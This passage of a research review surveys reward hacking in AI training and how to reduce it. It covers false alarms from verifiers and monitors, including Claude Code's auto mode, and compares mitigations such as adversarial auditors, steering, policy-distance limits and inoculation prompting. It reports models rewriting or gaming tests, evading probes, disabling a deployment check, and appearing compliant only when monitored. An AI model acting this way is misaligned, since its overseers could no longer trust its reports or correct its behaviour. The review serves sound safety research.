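Research on verifiers, the programs that decide whether an answer is correct, supports this explanation. A verifier that rejects a correct answer affects training much as a monitor that flags an honest one does. In an extreme experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, and another, OLMo, inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at the task after a delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't avoid rejection by changing its style, and it learns nothing from that subject.

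Wrong rejections can also cluster on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a case in which a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Such errors can leave every answer to a problem with the same reward, which removes the learning signal. *TinyV* (2025) found that wrong rejections made this more common, especially early in training.

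If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct answers, the chance that at least one gets credit falls to 57%. If monitors err on the same problems, they will penalise honest work most where the incentive to hack is already strongest.

### False alarms in a working product

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a monitor on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks users to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, a language model makes most of these decisions in two stages. The first stage is quick and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the flagged actions and clears those that seem harmless.

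| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real actions in sessions by Anthropic's employees, and those for overeager actions come from 52 real cases in which the agent did more than the user had authorised. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

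Overeager actions only partly overlap with reward hacking. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed a check before a deployment and tried again with the check switched off. Auto mode also lets agents edit files inside the project folder without consulting the monitor, so rewriting the project's tests would raise no alarm. The data are therefore better evidence of how burdensome false alarms are than of how well the monitor detects hacks.

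If one in 1,000 of the actions is overeager, the second stage raises the share of blocks that are justified from about 1% to 17%. But even a false positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. An agent that takes 200 such actions in a session has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Anthropic limits the disruption from false positives by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

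Computer security has a similar problem. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm wastes effort when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. Waiting for several alarms before acting works best when false alarms are independent. A monitor's false alarms may not be, because one wrong interpretation of the user's request can lead it to block several legitimate actions in a row.

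Results can be much worse on ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was, how much damage the agent could do and how risky the task was. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions and allowed 81.0% of the unacceptable ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 unacceptable actions it allowed never reached the monitor, because auto mode allows actions of that kind automatically. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figures for ordinary work, since the scenarios deliberately tested the limits of what the user had authorised, but a company with vaguer instructions or riskier tasks can't rely on the 0.4%.

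When people review the flags, false positives mainly waste their time. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detectors in the first table raise 617 flags per 10,000 attempts. If each flag takes five minutes to check, reviewers spend about 51 hours to confirm eight hacks.

Reviewers may not stay attentive for that long. Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, even if they had time to investigate every case. He cited security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms. Anthropic describes a similar fatigue among users who must approve each action, and reports that users approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, but a user who has approved a hundred harmless commands may well approve the next one without reading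 it.

### When the label itself is disputed

Measuring any of these error rates requires knowing which attempts are hacks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. An agent that follows the task can't pass, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating, though reasonable people could disagree.

One altered test wrongly required an object and its copy to refer to different Python classes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining that the two are the same class. The explanation was essentially right, and the edit made the test correct. Zhong and colleagues still count it as cheating, because they had told the agent not to modify the tests and to stop if it found a flawed one.

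Flagging the edit is correct if the concern is obedience, but it looks like a false positive if the concern is whether the software works. A customer who had asked the agent to repair outdated tests would want this change. A monitor that reads only the edited file can't detect whether the user permitted it.

Anthropic's monitor has trouble with the same distinction. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

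A shortcut can also produce working code. Jiang and colleagues found 150 attempts in which the agent took a shortcut and its code still passed the hidden tests. They count these as attempted but not successful hacks. A developer who cares only about the final program might not count them as hacks at all.

Disagreement about labels limits how accurately a low false positive rate can be measured. In Jiang and colleagues' data, two language models disagreed on the labels for 4.1% of 107,035 attempts. They would probably disagree less where hacks are rarer and most attempts are plainly honest. But if only 1% of attempts are hacks, a monitor needs a false positive rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct. An error of one or two percentage points in the labels could make it impossible to tell whether the monitor meets that standard.

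Zhong and colleagues ran their monitors on successful attempts at the original benchmarks, where honest solutions can pass, and expected the share of attempts flagged to equal the false positive rate. They checked some of the flagged attempts by hand and found that most were real cheating, so they treat the share flagged as an upper limit on the false positive rate.

### Restricting access to the tests

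Developers can avoid some false alarms by removing the opportunity to hack, but this also affects honest work. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests in their version of SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. By default, agents could read and edit the tests, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but it also lowered performance on the original benchmark. An agent that can't see the tests can't use them to work out what the program should do. Like the 9.1% loss of performance under Shihab and colleagues' combined mitigation, this loss affects even agents that would not have cheated.

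Making the tests read-only was a compromise. It restored the agents' honest performance and stopped them from passing by editing the tests. This was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way. Agents could still write code that recognised the test inputs or redefined when two values count as equal. Read-only access would also prevent an agent from repairing a broken test.

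Zhong and colleagues told agents to ask for human help, which would end the attempt, if they found an error in the task. This lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original benchmark fell only slightly. Asking for help also gives an agent something useful to do when it finds a broken test, but every unnecessary request takes up a person's time.

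Clearer instructions have even smaller drawbacks. On shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test. On the original problems, the prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance. However, even with the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems with contradictory tests, so a developer would need to test this remedy on each model.

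### How false alarms can bring hacking back

Operators who receive too many false alarms will usually raise the threshold for a flag, and the monitor then misses more hacks. In a real product, Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The extra misses are the only harm if the model is no longer being trained, but if training continues and the flags affect the reward, the higher threshold also increases the expected reward for hacking.

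In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the monitor's recall exceeds its false positive rate by a large enough gap, which depends on how many problems the model solves. If the model solves 30%, the required gap is 70 percentage points. A monitor with Shihab and colleagues' standard error rates meets this requirement with a gap of about 76 points, but at their stricter threshold the gap is about 65 points, and hacking earns more. This is one reason Wong and colleagues advise developers to accept more false positives in training.

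The example combines detectors for games and simulated robots with rewards from a coding experiment, so it shows only how the loop could work. Wong and colleagues' low-recall monitors failed to stop hacking, but the researchers set the thresholds themselves and did not study operators reacting to false alarms.

Such a loop would be hard to notice from the alarms alone. Suppose the base rate is 1% when the operators choose the stricter threshold, and hacking then spreads to 10% of attempts. Missed hacks would rise from about 18 to 325 per 10,000 attempts, but reviewers would see far fewer false alarms. Precision would rise from 12% to about 74%, partly because of the new threshold but mainly because hacks had become more common. Operators who judged the monitor by precision would conclude that raising the threshold had worked.

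## Ways to keep a mitigation effective

Developers can set different monitor thresholds for training and use. During training, a false alarm may mean losing only one of the many answers the model writes to a problem, so developers can accept more false alarms to catch more hacks. They can also train the monitor against an attacker, intervene while the model is in use, or limit what training can change.

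### Better monitors during training

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from their coding experiments to medical chat, where the model learns to agree with mistaken patients, and to biography writing, where it learns to invent facts because their number counts double in the reward. The researchers changed their original set-up in three ways:

- They lowered the threshold for a flag, which raises recall.
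- They replaced hard training examples with easier ones. In medical chat, this raised the average success rate before training from 25% to 56%.
- They used a more capable LLM judge. For probes, they screened out flagged answers instead of penalising them.

The table compares the hacking rate after training with the rate in runs without a monitor. The paper gives the changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

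| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points less hacking, performance 1.2 points lower |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points less hacking, no loss of performance |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points less hacking |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points less hacking |

The medical probe did well even though it was inaccurate. On stored answers, it caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of legitimate answers at the original threshold. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of legitimate answers. If 30% of the model's answers were hacks, removing everything flagged at the lower threshold would reduce hacks to about 17% of the training data. An inaccurate monitor can therefore help, as long as training can do without the legitimate answers it removes.

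The biography probe was less useful because its recall fell from 68% to about 30%, as described earlier. At the same threshold, it had flagged 32% of legitimate stored answers. If that rate stayed the same, the probe flagged invented biographies no more often than honest ones, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish the two. With this probe, easier examples and screening made hacking slightly more common.

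The improved biography judge fully suppressed hacking as the paper defines it, but the biographies were still less accurate than they could have been. A biography counts as a hack if it contains more than about ten claims and the subject's Wikipedia article supports fewer than 20% of them. With the improved judge, the model stopped padding its biographies and wrote about six claims in each. The article supported 32% of those claims on average, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

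Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully mitigated reward hacking without affecting performance. Their medical judge looks like an exception, since it reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. That level is probably above zero, because the model sometimes agreed with mistaken patients even before training.

The advice to accept many false positives suits training, especially with screening, but it doesn't suit a monitor that blocks answers after deployment. Used this way, the improved medical probe would withhold almost half of all legitimate answers from patients.

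The improved designs also need labelled examples. The researchers set the medical and biography thresholds using answers from runs in which the model had already learned to hack. A judge also has to score every answer, a total of 102,400 in a 400-step run. These designs mainly address adaptation. They do little about drift because the thresholds come from known hacks on known tasks.

### Training a monitor against an attacker

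Developers can look for a monitor's weaknesses before they rely on it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The "Hacker" is a language model that learns to exploit a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which ones they prefer. The "Auditor" is a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is genuine.

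The Auditor reads the internal states of the reward model, whose weights are frozen, so a policy can get past it only by writing different text. By contrast, the policies that evaded Wong and colleagues' probes did so partly by changing their own internal states.

In the first stage, the Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. A KL penalty is meant to keep the Hacker's language plausible. An answer that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.05 points, and one rated 10% likely loses about 1.15. The Hacker therefore learns to find exploits that the Auditor misses.

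The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from a selection of the Hacker's answers. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so each gets a suspicion score

S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the answer outscores the one people preferred. C measures whether the two answers score well for similar reasons. It is close to 1 if, in the reward model's internal states, the answer differs from a rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. With G = 2, an answer has a suspicion score of 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.8 if C is 0.1. Selecting answers this way requires no labelled hacks.

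The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. If the Auditor gets too far ahead, the Hacker receives no useful training signal, and if the Auditor falls behind, it misses new exploits. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it gets an update only when its average estimate of A for the Hacker's recent answers rises above 0.5, which suggests that the Hacker is evading detection. The Auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier exploits that were difficult for it, so that it doesn't forget them.

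In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severely doubtful answers lose reward. They used γ = 2 for sycophancy and excessive length and γ = 3 for code. Among high-scoring answers, genuine ones kept 79–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, judged by hidden tests.

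| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

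The Auditor removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy and kept almost all of the helpfulness gain. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's answers, so the benefit doesn't come only from having a collection of exploits. But the policy still gamed 18.4% of coding tasks, nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues' Auditor stops learning before the policy starts learning, although they criticise existing defences as static. They argue that the Auditor can cope with ordinary training because it has already faced a model trained to evade it, but they didn't test this by training a new attacker against the finished Auditor. The second stage gives the policy some incentive to evade the Auditor, since a missed exploit keeps most of its reward, but the results don't show how many of the remaining hacks were new.

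The closest test of unfamiliar exploits used an Auditor trained on one kind of hacking against another. Without a defence, the rate of code gaming was 61.3%. An Auditor trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%, but one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%, and one trained on length to 51.6%. Sycophancy and length were closer to each other, and the Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, almost as much as the one trained on length (162). The method may therefore cope with modest drift, but a very different exploit would probably require a new round against the Hacker.

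Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The method also needs a reward model whose internal states developers can read, so it doesn't apply directly where the reward comes only from software tests. And it produces a model that is good at hacking. When a Hacker was trained only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate also rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

### Steering a model while it is in use

After release, developers can adjust a model's internal states as it works and leave its weights alone. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass the altered tests. Their method has three steps:

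1. A language model labels the passages in records of the agent's work where the agent hacks or explicitly declines to hack. The researchers used 24 records to find the direction and 8 more to choose the settings.
2. The researchers average the internal states for each kind of passage, relative to the rest of the record. The difference gives a direction that points from declining towards hacking.
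3. While the agent reasons, the software measures how far each internal state lies along this direction. If the value exceeds a threshold, the software subtracts the excess.

With a threshold of −8, for example, a state at −5 moves back to −8 and a state at −10 stays where it is, so most work should continue undisturbed.

The researchers compared this with constant steering, which shifts every state by the same amount. They also tried a direction, found by optimisation, that makes statements such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely, and a prompt listing principles against reward hacking. The table shows some of the results, each from 60 runs on altered tasks and 60 on the original versions.

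| Intervention | Hacks on altered tasks | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Principles in the prompt | 2% | 77% |
| Averaged direction, threshold −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Averaged direction, threshold −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Optimised direction, threshold −8 | 2% | 63% |
| Optimised direction, constant steering | 0% | 82% |

Constant steering gave the best result, so these tests don't show that a threshold makes steering more effective. The advantage of a threshold is that steering changes fewer internal states. How much steering reduces capability is uncertain because the samples are small. The 90% confidence interval for the unsteered model's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, so a loss of several percentage points could go undetected.

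The prompt worked about as well as steering and is simpler, but Meek and colleagues consider it more fragile. When they added a sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, most of the benefit disappeared. They don't report testing steering with the same sentence, so they haven't shown that steering is less fragile.

On 309 natural-language requests from School of Reward Hacks, the model hacked in 42% of its answers without steering. The optimised direction from the coding tasks, applied with a threshold, reduced this only to 34%. Constant steering with an optimised coding direction reduced it to 23%, but 11% of answers became degenerate, up from 4%. The averaged direction, also applied constantly, reduced hacking to 28% with only 1% degenerate answers. A direction optimised for refusals that don't mention submitting code reduced hacking to 6%,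 with 11% degenerate answers.

All these settings came from a separate set of 91 natural-language examples, because the model's internal states were distributed differently on the new tasks. Drift after deployment would cause the same difficulty. The direction might still be useful when users bring new kinds of work, but developers would need new examples to find the right strength.

Steering makes a false positive less disruptive, because the agent keeps working after an unnecessary adjustment, but it can still have side effects. The agent usually declines to hack just before it finishes a task, so steering towards declining also pushes it towards finishing. It might give up too early on a hard but solvable problem. In another test, steering away from hacking made characters in short stories lie slightly less often, so a company that steered every request could alter legitimate fiction.

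The model can't adapt to the steering while its weights are fixed. That protection ends if the company trains on the steered sessions, as Cursor does with ordinary ones, because hacks that stay below the threshold could then earn reward. Steering takes little compute to run, but collecting the examples takes about three hours of GPU time per record.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Unlike the methods above, limiting how far training moves a policy requires neither examples of hacks nor an attacker that can produce them. It relies on the assumption that a proxy is trustworthy for the kind of behaviour its designers had in mind. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when a policy moves away from this base behaviour.

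Suppose both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, where their correlation is r. If the new policy gains ΔP in proxy reward, its gain in true reward, ΔR, satisfies

ΔR ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it takes each action in each situation. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain, and any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

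With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy moves further and χ² reaches 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement. Training can maximise the bound without measuring the true reward.

Laidlaw recommends a χ² penalty over the more common KL penalty. The two differ most for behaviour that was almost absent before training. If a hack goes from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts, the KL divergence is about 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500. The penalty also covers the situations a policy reaches, because a single unusual action, such as opening a file of answers, can change everything an agent does afterwards. Laidlaw reports that this method outperformed KL penalties in five environments, including one with learning from human feedback.

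A weak KL penalty may achieve very little. Wong and colleagues used a small one in all their runs, and their models still learned to hack. A stronger penalty also restricts legitimate progress, because a correct solution that the base policy almost never finds is penalised as heavily as an equally rare hack. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty lowered sycophancy by 13.8 points and the helpfulness score by 9.1.

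This approach gives the policy no monitor to evade, but it can become less effective as the tasks change. The correlation r applies to the base policy on its original tasks, and a developer who can't measure the true reward can't easily check whether r still holds on new ones.

### Testing each experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, allow an agent to move far from its starting behaviour but check what it learns along the way. The agent first trains on experience that contains no hacks. From this it learns to predict rewards and to estimate the longer-term value of its actions. It then handles each new experience as follows:

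1. If the reward is close to the prediction, the agent accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the software makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both copies with the original agent's current estimates.
4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards the experience and restarts the task. Otherwise, the agent may learn from it.

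In one test, an agent earns points for moving a box upwards. In the full version of the task, a faulty tile gives 5 points, and the highest-scoring strategy is to keep triggering it while moving the box down. An agent that learned from this reward would start moving the box the wrong way. The check rejects the experience because the original agent's estimates still favour moving the box up. When the researchers changed the layout so that collecting the bonus no longer interfered with the task, the check accepted the experience.

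If the scores are always within ε of true performance, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and to accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε. However, developers can't verify this bound without access to the true reward.

In four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while the ordinary learning algorithms hacked the reward. In the robot tasks, its agents also did much better than agents that stopped learning after the initial training. The method can therefore prevent hacking while still letting agents improve, at least in small environments.

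The method sometimes still requires developers to know the hack. For the grid environments, Opryshko and colleagues collected the initial experience in versions with the loophole removed. For the robots, they could use experience from random behaviour, but only because it was unlikely to trigger the faulty sensors or hidden button. In a tomato-watering task, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method also needed a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't fool.

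Extending this to language models would be difficult. If each copy needed 100 updates, a single check would take 200, half as many as a full 400-step run in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. Checking only surprising rewards takes less compute, but a successful hack earns the same reward from software tests as a correct answer, so its reward would seem surprising only when the agent expected to fail.

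The method has no separate monitor for a policy to evade, but its estimates are continually updated from accepted experience, so an undetected hack can make later checks less reliable. After a false positive, the agent loses one experience and has to restart. Legitimate changes in the task could cause many false positives, because the initial estimates reflect the old task.

### Permitting the hack during training

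With inoculation prompting, developers accept that a model may hack in training and try to limit what else it learns from doing so. This matters because, according to Beigi and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model that learns to exploit a reward can also learn to appear compliant when monitored and pursue other aims when it isn't.

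Because the hack is requested in the training prompt, the model is following instructions when it overwrites the tests. Training still rewards the hack, but is less likely to teach the model that it may break rules whenever doing so earns reward.

A model may still be able to hack after developers remove the request to do so. In *Countdown-Code*, one hint in the prompt was enough to make other models hack. User instructions that resemble the training prompt might likewise bring the hack back, so the method could become less effective if people start phrasing their requests differently.

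Inoculation prompting avoids false positives because it flags nothing, and it gives the policy no monitor to adapt to. It is also easy to set up, since developers only have to write the instruction, though it reduced the number of correct solutions in *Countdown-Code*. But developers can write a specific instruction only if they already know about the hack.

### Comparing the approaches

Drift is the hardest of the three causes to address, because every approach depends on examples, tasks or prompts from before the change. Whichever approach developers use, they still have to watch for changes, for example by replaying real conversations with each new model. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has compared all six approaches.

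| Approach | Drift | Adaptation | False positives | Labels needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved monitors in training | Weak: thresholds come from known hacks | Helps, but less if the monitor misses new hacks | Accepts more of them | Labelled hacks and honest answers | A probe or judge checks every training answer |
| Monitor trained against an attacker | Partial: transfers to similar hacks | Strong in tests, but no fresh attacker | 4–7% in tests | Human preferences, no labelled hacks | High before training, low afterwards |
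| Steering with a threshold | Partial: needs new settings for new tasks | None while weights stay fixed | Mild: adjusts the agent without stopping it | Labelled passages from a few dozen records | Low |
| Limit on distance from a reference policy | Weak if the proxy fails on new tasks | No monitor to evade | Also restricts legitimate progress | None for hacks, but a trusted reference policy | Moderate: compares policies throughout training |
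| Testing each experience before learning | Uncertain: depends on the initial experience | No separate monitor, but errors can build up | Discards the experience and restarts the task | Initial experience without hacks | High: trains two copies for each check |
| Inoculation prompting | Weak if users' prompts resemble the training prompt | No monitor to evade | None | A description of the hack | Very low |
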